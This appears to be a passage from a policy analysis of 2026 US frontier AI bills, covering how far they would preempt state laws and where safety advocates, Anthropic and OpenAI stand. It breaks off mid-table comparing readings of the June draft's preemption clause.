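The bluntest version of this view comes from a June letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune, which the advertising watchdog Check My Ads published. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the public employees' union AFSCME and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power. They asked for a strong federal floor and told Congress not to impose a ceiling during "the most consequential years this technology will ever have". They left room for a deal, but on demanding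 terms. They said Congress should not take state laws away until it was ready to offer far stronger protections in each area those laws cover.

ARI's position has a similar structure. It objects that the ceiling has no end date and starts before the auditors are ready, and an organization opposed to all ceilings would have no reason to raise those complaints. Carson's June statement reads like a flat refusal, but his July statement reads more like a list of demands.

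A sunset clause or a federal regulator that could update its rules could also weaken the argument about speed. The sunset would give states their powers back after a few years, and the regulator might respond to new dangers faster than a legislature. Someone who would refuse a ceiling even on those terms has to believe that states will use their powers better than the federal government would. Distrust of federal agencies is a common reason to believe this.

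### What counts as a binding safety rule?

Advocates who would give up state power in exchange for binding safety rules need to say what they mean by "binding". All the frontier laws and bills require developers to do something, but they differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Requirement | Where it appears | What a developer must do | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
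| Safety framework | State laws, June draft, July bill | Follow its own published plan | The developer |
| Compliance audit | Illinois SB 315, June draft, July bill | Let an outsider check that it obeyed the rules and its plan | The developer |
| Adequacy audit | June draft; July bill for very large developers | Let an outsider judge its safeguards | The auditor gives a judgment, but the developer still decides on release |
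| Minimum requirements for frameworks | July bill | Write a plan that meets them | Partly the Commerce Department |
| Emergency order | July bill | Suspend or restrict a model | The commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Get permission to release an advanced model | The federal government |
| Safety standards | SAFE AI Act | Meet them before release or internal use | The federal government |

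A compliance audit holds a developer to its promises, but a developer that promised little can pass easily. An adequacy audit is closer to a safety rule, because an outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough. In the June draft, however, a bad report would not have stopped a release, and Steinhauser rejected the draft despite its audits.

An emergency order clearly binds the developer, but only if an official chooses to issue one. Carson credited the sponsors for including this power but objected that the company would still make the first decision to release a model. A power to order corrections would be closer to what he seems to want, if the regulator could use it as soon as an auditor found the safeguards inadequate. The July bill provides for corrections only as a step toward an emergency order.

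The minimum requirements for frameworks are harder to classify because the bill leaves their content to the Commerce Department. The department could tell developers which risks they must rule out before releasing a model, which would be a binding safety rule, or it could only list the topics a framework must discuss, which would be much like SB 53. An advocate who accepted preemption in exchange for these requirements would be giving up state law before knowing what they were.

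Anyone who insists on binding federal safety standards in exchange for preemption is asking Congress for more than the states have enacted. But a federal ceiling would also take away the states' chance to pass stricter laws later, and California's November recommendations show that this chance has some value. The demand looks excessive if one counts only the existing state laws. The result of Steinhauser's test likewise depends on whether "preempts" refers to the laws states have now or to all the laws they might pass.

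If someone tries to add preemption to one of the bills now in Congress, advocates who require binding standards ought to refuse it in Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets none. The text of the SAFE AI Act would meet their demand, but they would also need to keep state laws in force until its standards took effect.

### When the ceiling is wider than the federal rules

At ARI's press conference in June, Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime" because it would stop states from regulating AI development (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). The ban would cover far more models than the federal frontier rules would.

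Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, also objected to the breadth of the preemption clause. He argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the June draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping preemption still made it worse than no law. The sponsors then narrowed the clause, and within a week of the new bill's introduction, Trahan was quoting Bullock's opinion that it was "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Bullock still saw flaws in it. Encode, which had helped ARI gather petitions against the June draft, also came to view the July version more favorably.

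This is the clearest case of people who had refused preemption changing their minds because the text changed. The narrower clause may not have been the reason, because the sponsors added emergency orders and minimum requirements for frameworks at the same time. The same changes only partly satisfied ARI, which feared that courts might interpret even the new wording too broadly.

A ceiling can also take effect too early, before the federal rules do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which welcomed the July bill, joined ARI in objecting to this gap and asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The sponsors could have met this objection without giving up much by ending each state duty only when the matching federal one took effect. Developers would still have ended up with one set of rules, though somewhat later.

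The November revision went further. Because it leaves stronger state laws in place, it removes ARI's objections to the timing, reach and permanence of preemption and satisfies Steinhauser's test. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption from all three main bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. That absence also lets the groups that refused in June and July support a federal bill without saying which ceiling on state laws, if any, they would accept. They will have to answer that question if Obernolte makes preemption a condition of rejoining the bill, or if Trump makes it a condition of signing.

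## Who in the safety community supports a deal, and on what conditions?

In 2025, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that safety advocates should let Congress override some state AI laws in exchange for strong federal rules on frontier AI. Congress had not yet offered any such rules. When the June 2026 draft offered some, Charlie Bullock of LawAI rejected it but described a kind of preemption he would accept. The sponsors moved closer to his version in July, and several critics of the draft then praised the new bill. Few of them said whether they accepted its limits on the states, so firm support for a deal may be less common than the July endorsements suggest.

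### Two prices from 2025

Leicht was responding to Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had worked in the Trump administration. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed a short federal statute. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification" describing how they intend the model to behave. In return, for three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure.

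Ball wants disclosure because he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but he worries at least as much about overregulation by the states, which he has written about since the newsletter's early days. He thought detailed government rules on frontier risk would probably cause more problems than they solved.

Ball's proposed limits on the states would have expired after three years, whereas the preemption in the July 2026 bill is permanent. The federal disclosure duties in his proposal would have stayed in force after the limits expired.

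Leicht liked Ball's general direction but wanted more in return for preemption. He thought the proposal mainly offered safety advocates the chance to turn SB 53 into federal law, and he didn't think SB 53 was in enough danger to justify large concessions to save it. He wanted at least some fairly hands-off testing of models before release, or minimal rules that apply to a company as a whole instead of to each model. In exchange, he would have accepted preemption of state laws on frontier safety and on some other subjects where a burdensome patchwork seemed likely.

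Leicht deliberately proposed an uneven trade. He told safety advocates to keep the federal rules narrower than the preemption and not to add measures on AI's present harms, because each addition would give the other side less reason to agree. A state law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, might be preempted without any federal replacement. He expected the next Congress to debate whatever the deal left out. He wanted a deal quickly because he thought public worry about jobs and children would soon draw attention away from frontier safety.

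By June 2026, Leicht judged the Great American AI Act good for safety, though he acknowledged reasons to oppose it. The draft combined audits with broad preemption, which was roughly the trade he had described.

### What Bullock would accept

Bullock opposed the same draft even though he thought its federal rules were well worth having. He wanted federal rules mainly because the government needs practice at regulating AI. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, it may need close regulation, and Bullock thinks only the federal government has the resources and the constitutional role to provide it. An agency cannot learn that job in a few months, so he wants it to start now. He credits Leicht with making the same point.

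Bullock cited a recent example of the government acting without preparation. On June 12, the administration used its export control powers to bar Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock did not say whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had to improvise, using powers Congress had designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process.

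He also thought the federal rules could do things the state laws couldn't. For example, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives a cursory description of its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to make it write a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents.

Bullock sees a similar weakness in the Illinois audits. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will have a reason to compete by causing developers as little trouble as possible. Illinois could in theory police this, but he doubts that any state has the staff to run a complicated auditing program for technology companies based elsewhere. A federal agency that could license auditors and revoke their licenses would have a better chance.

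He objected to the breadth of the preemption clause, which he thought would also block tougher laws that states might pass over the next three years. But he thought one-to-one preemption would be "a very reasonable compromise". If the sponsors could show that their clause did no more than that, he expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community to support the draft or stay neutral.

Leicht and Bullock disagree about what makes a deal possible. Leicht thought broad preemption would win over people who want less regulation, and that they would not accept a much narrower version. Bullock thought it would create unnecessary opposition, because child-safety laws have powerful supporters who would get nothing from a bill about catastrophic risk. The July bill followed Bullock's approach and still had three Republican sponsors, which suggests that at least some Republicans would accept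 narrower preemption than Leicht assumed. But the House never voted on it, so nobody knows whether enough Republicans would have supported it.

Bullock also asked for two fixes to the federal half. He wanted a clear penalty for developers that ignore an auditor's finding of inadequate safeguards, and protection for employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law. The draft protected only reports of lawbreaking, which made it weaker than SB 53 on this point.

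The July bill only partly met these conditions, since it narrowed the preemption but dropped the whistleblower section. Bullock praised it anyway, so his support evidently does not depend on whistleblower protection. But he said the bill still had flaws he wanted fixed, and that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

### The July endorsements

Some of the ten favorable comments that Trahan's office collected in July came from critics of the June draft, including Encode. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the new bill "meaningfully better" and credited the sponsors with taking criticism seriously. He said that some important issues remained, without naming them, and that Encode would keep working with the sponsors. Encode's tone had clearly changed, but Calvin did not say that Congress should pass the bill as written.

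AVERI works on how outsiders can audit AI companies. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, had concerns about the June draft but later wrote that the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions "should inspire confidence" that Congress was learning quickly. AVERI still objected to the timing of preemption and asked the sponsors to clarify some of the audit rules.

Other comments dealt mainly with the federal half. Caleb Knapp, whose comment Trahan's office attributed to Secure AI Now, said the bill was not perfect and that Congress should have set standards a year earlier for testing models before release. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, expressed no reservations. He liked the bill's reliance on a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Leicht thought the bill was "actually worth going for" because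 outside evaluations would show the government what AI companies do with models they have not released.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, joined them later. It had opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, says the narrower July clause answered the group's central concern. This is the sponsor's account, but it fits the group's earlier objection. Public Knowledge also wants binding rules for frontier models before and after release, so the bill's stronger federal powers may also have helped win its support.

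Two more supporters work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank. Samuel Hammond, its chief economist, praised the bill as "light-touch" because it covers only a handful of companies. His colleague Daniel King urged the House to pass it. Neither had been a critic of preemption. King thought even the June clause was measured, since it would have spared developers conflicting state rules while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

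| Who | View of the June draft | View of the July bill | What they still wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton Leicht, Carnegie | Good for safety, with some reasons to oppose it | Worth pursuing | Nothing in his July comment |
| Charlie Bullock, LawAI | Worse than no law, because of its preemption | Best AI safety bill yet | Repairs to flaws he did not name |
| Encode | Helped collect petitions against it | "Meaningfully better" | Repairs to issues it did not name |
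| AVERI | Its US policy director had concerns | Strongest federal proposal yet | State laws in force until replacements are ready; clearer audit rules |
| Caleb Knapp, Secure AI Now | The Alliance for Secure AI, where he also works, opposed it | Strongest federal frontier bill yet | Unspecified improvements |
| Fathom | – | Praised its use of independent verifiers | Nothing in its July comment |
| Public Knowledge | Opposed it, because of its preemption | Best proposal "so far" | Nothing in the sponsor's account |
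| Foundation for American Innovation | King thought its preemption was measured | Supported it | Wider coverage of developers |

### Praise for the bill and consent to preemption

A sponsor's office chose these comments, so they cannot show how safety advocates as a whole were divided. For example, they do not include the mixed verdict from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Preemption comes up in only two of the ten comments, both from AVERI. AVERI asks for state laws to survive until the federal rules are ready, which implies that it could accept losing those laws afterward. Bullock had already said that he would accept one-to-one preemption. What Encode and Knapp would accept is less clear. Each may have decided that the July clause was a reasonable concession in exchange for the federal rules, or may have hoped to get the rules and remove the clause later.

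A bill can also be the strongest federal proposal so far and still be worse than keeping the state laws. Bullock praised the June draft's federal rules in much the same terms but concluded that the draft would do more harm than good.

Public statements could also understate a group's support for a deal. In 2025, Leicht suggested that groups with close allies in other campaigns could voice mild reservations in public while privately telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight it. We therefore can't tell from such reservations whether a group would oppose the bill in a close vote.

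### Would competing auditors be strict?

Most of the July supporters like the bill's outside audits, but they disagree about what would keep the auditors honest. King expects competition to help. He argues that auditors would build up a record, and that developers would avoid any that charged more or were known to be slow or incompetent. But a developer might also prefer an auditor that asks few questions, so a market that rewards speed and low prices could produce the lenient audits that Bullock fears in Illinois.

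Licensing is supposed to prevent this, since the Commerce Department could revoke the license of an auditor that did biased or shoddy work. But the July bill requires a licensed auditor only for very large developers. A company with $2 billion in revenue could hire an unlicensed firm for its yearly compliance audit if the firm showed basic competence. Someone who shares Bullock's worry should want those auditors to be licensed too.

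King's think tank favors light regulation, but his own requests would make the bill stricter. He points out that a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A company that spent $12 billion developing AI but had not sold anything would escape the adequacy audits. It would not even count as a large developer, so it would not need a safety framework. King wants either test to be enough. He would also let the government lower the 10²⁶-operation threshold, in case better methods produce equally dangerous models with less computing power.

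King thinks leaving technical safety standards out of the statute is one of the bill's best features, because they would soon be out of date. Advocates who want the government to decide what is safe enough see the omission as a weakness. Both sides could support the same bill and then fight over how the Commerce Department should use it.

### Reactions in the fall

The July supporters faced another test in October, when Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The July clause covered nearly the same three subjects, but the October draft's federal rules were weaker. Auditors would have registered with the Commerce Department without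 needing a license. The department would have needed a federal court's approval to block a model, whereas the July bill let the commerce secretary issue the order.

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to Stanciuc, Bullock warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Their reactions suggest that both insist on strong federal powers in return for preemption, as well as on keeping it narrow. But some of the anger may have been about the wording of Anthropic's preemption clause, which the company admitted was imprecise and promised to rewrite.

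Under Trahan's November revision, these supporters no longer had to give up stronger state laws. By early December, Hashim and colleagues considered the revision the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills and the SAFE AI Act the strongest. They called the new bills an "immensely positive sign" but worried that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect too late.

The July bill no longer looks like the best offer available to safety advocates. In July, its supporters compared it with a June draft that preempted far more state law. If the sponsors brought the July clause back now, those supporters would compare it with three bills that leave stronger state laws in place. Bullock could still accept it under his stated terms, and AVERI would presumably ask again for a delay. Encode has not said publicly what terms it would accept.

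## Where do the AI developers stand?

Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as safety-minded companies, and both have supported state transparency laws while asking Congress for a national standard. Anthropic fought the 2025 moratorium and has mostly asked for more regulation since, apart from the draft bill that leaked in October 2026. OpenAI first asked the federal government to shield it from state law in return for voluntary reviews, but now wants mandatory federal rules.

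### Anthropic's terms for preemption

In May 2025, Anthropic annoyed White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the moratorium (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an op-ed calling the ten-year ban "far too blunt" for a technology that was advancing "head-spinningly fast", according to Semafor. He wanted a federal law requiring leading developers to disclose their safety policies. Until Congress passed one, states could adopt disclosure rules that would later give way to the federal standard (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). Amodei therefore accepted preemption in principle but objected to giving up state law without a federal standard in return.

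In July 2025, Anthropic published a transparency proposal that either Congress or a state could adopt. Under it, the largest developers would publish safety frameworks and model reports and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September even though, according to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it had "long advocated for a federal framework".

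Its price went up in 2026. On June 10, six days after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework with four conditions for preemption:

- Congress should first enact a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.
- The law should displace state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators.
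- Courts should not infer any further preemption, and people should still be able to sue under state law.
- A developer that complies with the federal rules should get no immunity from those suits.

The measures include independent evaluators for every covered developer, whistleblower protection and some way for the government to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a post introducing the framework, says this last power should go beyond "existing proposals in Congress". The post does not name the Great American AI Act, but that draft did not meet this standard, since it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

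The July FRONTIER Act came closer to Anthropic's terms, with emergency orders and narrower preemption. It still fell short of Anthropic's first condition because it had no whistleblower section and required only very large developers to get an outside assessment of their safeguards. If Anthropic had applied its terms strictly, it would have asked Congress to strengthen the bill before preempting any state laws.

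### The October draft

Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that angered Nathan Calvin of Encode when it leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe the bill's terms, which the table compares with those of the June framework.

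| Subject | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Possibly licensed; an agency could rate them and assign them at random | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
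| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal court, which owes no deference to the department or the evaluators |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews who is covered each year and might write further rules | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State law | Displaced only on specific functions; lawsuits survive | Frontier safety laws displaced; child-safety laws survive; states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

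Most of these choices had some basis in the framework, which listed court enforcement as one way to prevent abuse of the blocking power and treated licensing as an option to explore. The drafters repeatedly picked the lighter option. The ban on state suspensions is harder to reconcile with June's terms, since it applied to state courts as well as legislatures. Hashim reported that Calvin thought the ban would probably make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a dangerous model.

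Hashim also thought the draft improved on the July bill in its rules for company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he thought its rigidity was indefensible. The draft would have preempted state laws, and the Commerce Department could not have set standards, so only another act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

Anthropic's explanation of the draft shifted over the following weeks. In October, a spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, then said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law, partly because Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development were not ready to be turned into policy. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*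 (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is showing Congress what it is asking for, even if it would like more.

Amodei went further in early December, in a post on X that appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that its preemption language was too broad. He took responsibility for both, but said he had never read the draft because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices, not a serious attempt to pass a law.

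In the same post, he promised that Anthropic would support federal law mainly as a floor. He also committed it to the ideas in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including mandatory tests and audits, evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement. This puts Anthropic close to the bills now in Congress. But the word "mainly" leaves room for some preemption, and Amodei describes his general strategy as seeking the strongest law politically possible. If Trump will sign only a bill that preempts some state law, that strategy could lead Anthropic back to a deal.

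### OpenAI's path to mandatory rules

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed letting companies volunteer their models for review by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. In return, the government would protect the companies from some liability and from state rules on frontier model security. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive. The proposal would have given safety advocates much less than any of the 2026 frontier bills would, because companies could have declined the review.

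That August, while California was considering SB 53, Lehane wrote to Newsom with a milder request. He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would have kept its law but chosen to accept outside checks. SB 53 includes a small part of this idea in its clause on equivalent federal incident reports. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", in a statement that Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, quoted in a letter opposing preemption.

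OpenAI's record on state bills in 2026 is mixed. In April, it supported Illinois SB 3444, which would limit when people could sue a developer over disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. This protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would thus make transparency a legal defense, an approach Anthropic expressly rejects in its June framework.

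OpenAI has also backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for auditors, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bills would add to developers' duties beyond those in SB 53, so OpenAI now supports more than the lightest state rules available.

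It explains the combination as "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published a week before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, praised the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward a common baseline that the federal government could turn into a national standard. On this theory, state laws are useful because they resemble one another, and a state that went much further than the rest would be a problem.

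On June 2, OpenAI set out its own plan for a federal law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of that plan, Khan (2026) warned that state laws could be preempted before their replacements existed. ARI and AVERI later made much the same objection to the July bill.

### The other large developers

Google, Meta and Microsoft have been less willing to defend states' power to regulate AI. In June 2025, while Anthropic was opposing the moratorium, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for all three companies and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass it. Meta later spoke favorably of SB 53, and Matsui cited Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the industry could accept the law. Google DeepMind voluntarily publishes a safety policy, and its chief executive called for internationally agreed rules in 2025. A company can hold that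 view and still want to stop states from regulating AI, since 50 state legislatures are a poor substitute for an international agreement.

We can't infer from a trade association's statement what any one member company would accept, because its members have different interests. When the sponsors introduced the July bill, TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the country needed a federal framework. It also called the June draft, which ARI had rejected, "a constructive starting point".

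### What each company gains from uniform rules

Any large developer would find a single federal law easier to follow than several state laws, but the companies' other interests differ. Anthropic already publishes much of what its framework would require, so a mandatory version would burden it less than a rival with a thin safety policy, such as xAI, and would stop such a rival from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. The framework covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, so most of the burden would fall on large competitors and very little on start-ups.

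Anthropic also has unusual reasons to want limits on federal power. Its relationship with Trump had broken down earlier in 2026, according to The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the administration issued the order that led the company to withdraw Fable 5. Trump said a week later that he did not see the company as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). A law that made officials prove their case in court would have protected Anthropic from orders like this. Hashim thinks the October draft shows Anthropic trying to protect itself from a capricious administration.

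OpenAI's early requests put more weight on liability. Its 2025 proposal and the Illinois bill both offered developers legal protection in exchange for openness about safety. A company that might face billions of dollars in claims after a disaster could value that protection far more than avoiding the cost of filing the same incident report in three states.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics accuse the developers of wanting regulation for selfish reasons, but disagree about whether the rules are too strict or too weak. Opponents of regulation suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June framework would revive this accusation. In December, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) observed that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own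 proposals on every frontier company, and that those proposals had been poorly received elsewhere.

Many safety advocates and critics of the industry have the opposite worry, that developers support mild transparency rules to head off stricter ones. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter to Senate leaders, called the ban on state regulation the heart of the June draft and the rest "wrapping". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow. State legislation gives this suspicion some support, since CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

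Amodei explains that pattern differently. He says a strong bill can become law only if at least one large developer besides Anthropic is willing to stay neutral. By his account, Anthropic wrote a stronger draft that fed into SB 53, but it had to be weakened to meet this condition. Anthropic then pushed for stronger bills in several states and, he says, played a key role in passing the Illinois law. It has also funded opponents of Leading the Future, a political committee that fights AI regulation.

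Amodei also thinks advocates misjudged the chances of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and helped to unite the opponents of regulation by pushing something too strong. Senator Scott Wiener had amended the bill partly in response to Anthropic's suggestions, and the company gave it guarded support while calling some parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Yet Newsom himself revived parts of the bill two years later. Amodei could answer that politics had changed by then, but it is hard to argue that the bill permanently damaged the cause.

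Anthropic helped Illinois require audits and asked for a federal power to block models, which a company simply trying to prevent stricter rules would have had little reason to do. The critics' best evidence is the October draft, which would have overridden the Illinois audits and replaced them with reviews by evaluators who certified themselves. Amodei calls the draft a mistake that played a small part in the company's work. Advocates can test that claim by watching whether Anthropic supports the current House bills without asking for weaker blocking powers.

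Amodei also asks advocates not to dismiss Anthropic's views as self-serving when they draw on its experience of training and releasing models. He argues that an agency free to block any model might approve releases carelessly, while one that had to justify its decisions in court would work more rigorously. This is a reasonable case for judicial review, but it doesn't explain an omission that Calvin pointed out in the October draft. The draft required the court to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

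### Where developers and advocates want the same text

Anthropic's June conditions closely resemble the one-to-one preemption that Bullock called a reasonable compromise. Bullock wanted to avoid a fight with child-safety groups, while Anthropic would get a single set of rules for its most expensive safety work and could still let states regulate chatbots for children.

They also both want the government to follow a set procedure before it restricts a model. Bullock criticized the June order against Anthropic as improvised, and the company wants protection from future orders. Both could support a law with clear grounds for action and a right of appeal, but they would disagree if the procedure made the government too slow to stop a model that was about to cause a disaster.

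In its framework, Anthropic warned that developers might shop for the most lenient auditor and suggested assigning highly rated ones at random. Advocates want this because they fear that lax audits will miss dangers. A developer that takes its own tests seriously also has a commercial reason to want it, since a rival with a more lenient auditor could release its models sooner.

OpenAI and safety advocates agree mostly on state legislation. Both can back a California bill on independent assessments, but OpenAI sees it as a model for a uniform national rule, while many advocates want California to remain free to go further. They can therefore work together on state bills for years and still disagree over a federal bill that bars states from setting stricter rules.

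## Would the proposed laws displace only frontier safety rules, or much more?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the preemption in the June 2026 draft "sweeping", while Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, considered the same clause extremely narrow. If Chilson is right, the draft would have done little more than replace state frontier laws with federal ones, but if Bullock is right, states would also have lost laws on chatbots, hiring software and training data, many of which matter a great deal to safety advocates' allies.

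### What the June clause covers

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids states to adopt, keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines the key terms as follows:

- A **model** is the set of numerical weights that a machine learning process has calculated from training data.
- **Development** is what a developer does to a model before deploying it. This includes choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for deployment.
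- **Deployment** means making the model available for use, for copying or for combination with other software.

Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version, no matter how small the model is. A start-up that adapts a free model to answer tax questions would be a developer, as would a company that trains a small model to rank job applicants.

The draft exempts state laws that apply to activities "upon or after" deployment, including laws on products and services built with a model. It also exempts laws of general applicability, but it is unclear which laws that phrase covers. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, which criticizes similar wording in the White House's March framework, gives the example of a state law requiring employers to check automated hiring tools for bias. The law applies a general ban on discrimination, but its text singles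 out AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found no cases that help much in predicting how courts would treat such a law, and expected the question to take years to settle.

### Bullock's argument

No existing preemption statute uses the June wording, "specifically regulating", so Bullock compares it with similar phrases that courts have interpreted. Bullock thinks it is narrower than "relating to", which can preempt any state law connected to the subject, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on commercial email, which preempts a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Bullock also thinks courts would probably look at a law's effects as well as its text.

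His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk and argued that the ban only regulated sales. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If California could avoid preemption this way, any state could control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

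A state might try something similar with AI by banning the sale of any model that has not gone through a certain kind of training. Bullock expects courts to treat this as regulation of development. He would extend the principle to any law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model, even if the law is written to regulate deployment.

The meat case supports the first part of this argument better than the second. The federal meat statute had broader preemption language, as Bullock acknowledges, and no exemption for state laws on sales. The June draft expressly protects state laws on the distribution, offering and use of AI products. A court would have to give that exemption some effect, and it could not do so if every law that influenced training counted as a law on development. Bullock accepts that the exemption would save some laws that influence training,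 but he doesn't say how a court would identify which ones.

### Chilson's reply

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (Chilson, 2026) argues that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft says "AI model development". A model is only one component of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Chilson estimates that companies release dozens of significant frontier models a year, while people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and probably millions. Most of these people never train a model.

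Chilson thinks state laws add to the confusion because they use the word "developer" differently. Colorado's SB 189, for example, distinguishes companies that build automated decision tools from companies that use them. A business that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model is a developer under Colorado law, but under the June draft it is working with a model that someone has already deployed. So he thinks most of SB 189 would survive, but Bullock says the draft would almost certainly preempt the law.

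Bullock and Chilson also disagree about a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Bullock reads "developing" literally and thinks the ban would be preempted. Chilson points out that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, which makes the ban look more like a rule about deployed products.

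Chilson is right that Bullock's shorthand makes the clause sound broader than it is, and his point is strongest against the Texas and Colorado examples. But Bullock quotes the full clause, and his argument about *National Meat* still works when the word "model" is restored. Chilson also treats model developers as mainly a few companies with enormous budgets, but the draft's definitions cover anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model. A vendor that trains its own model to screen job applicants could therefore use the June clause to challenge Colorado's rules.

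Bullock and Chilson agree that courts would not let a state escape preemption through clever wording. They disagree about state laws that regulate a product but that a company can obey only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the June clause would probably preempt such laws. Chilson doubts that a court would say they "specifically" regulate model development, and he thinks few of them exist.

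### Three state laws under both readings

| State law | June draft, according to Bullock | June draft, according to Chilson | Likely result under the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (frontier transparency) | Preempted | Preempted | Mostly preempted |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Almost certainly preempted | Partly preempted | Survives |
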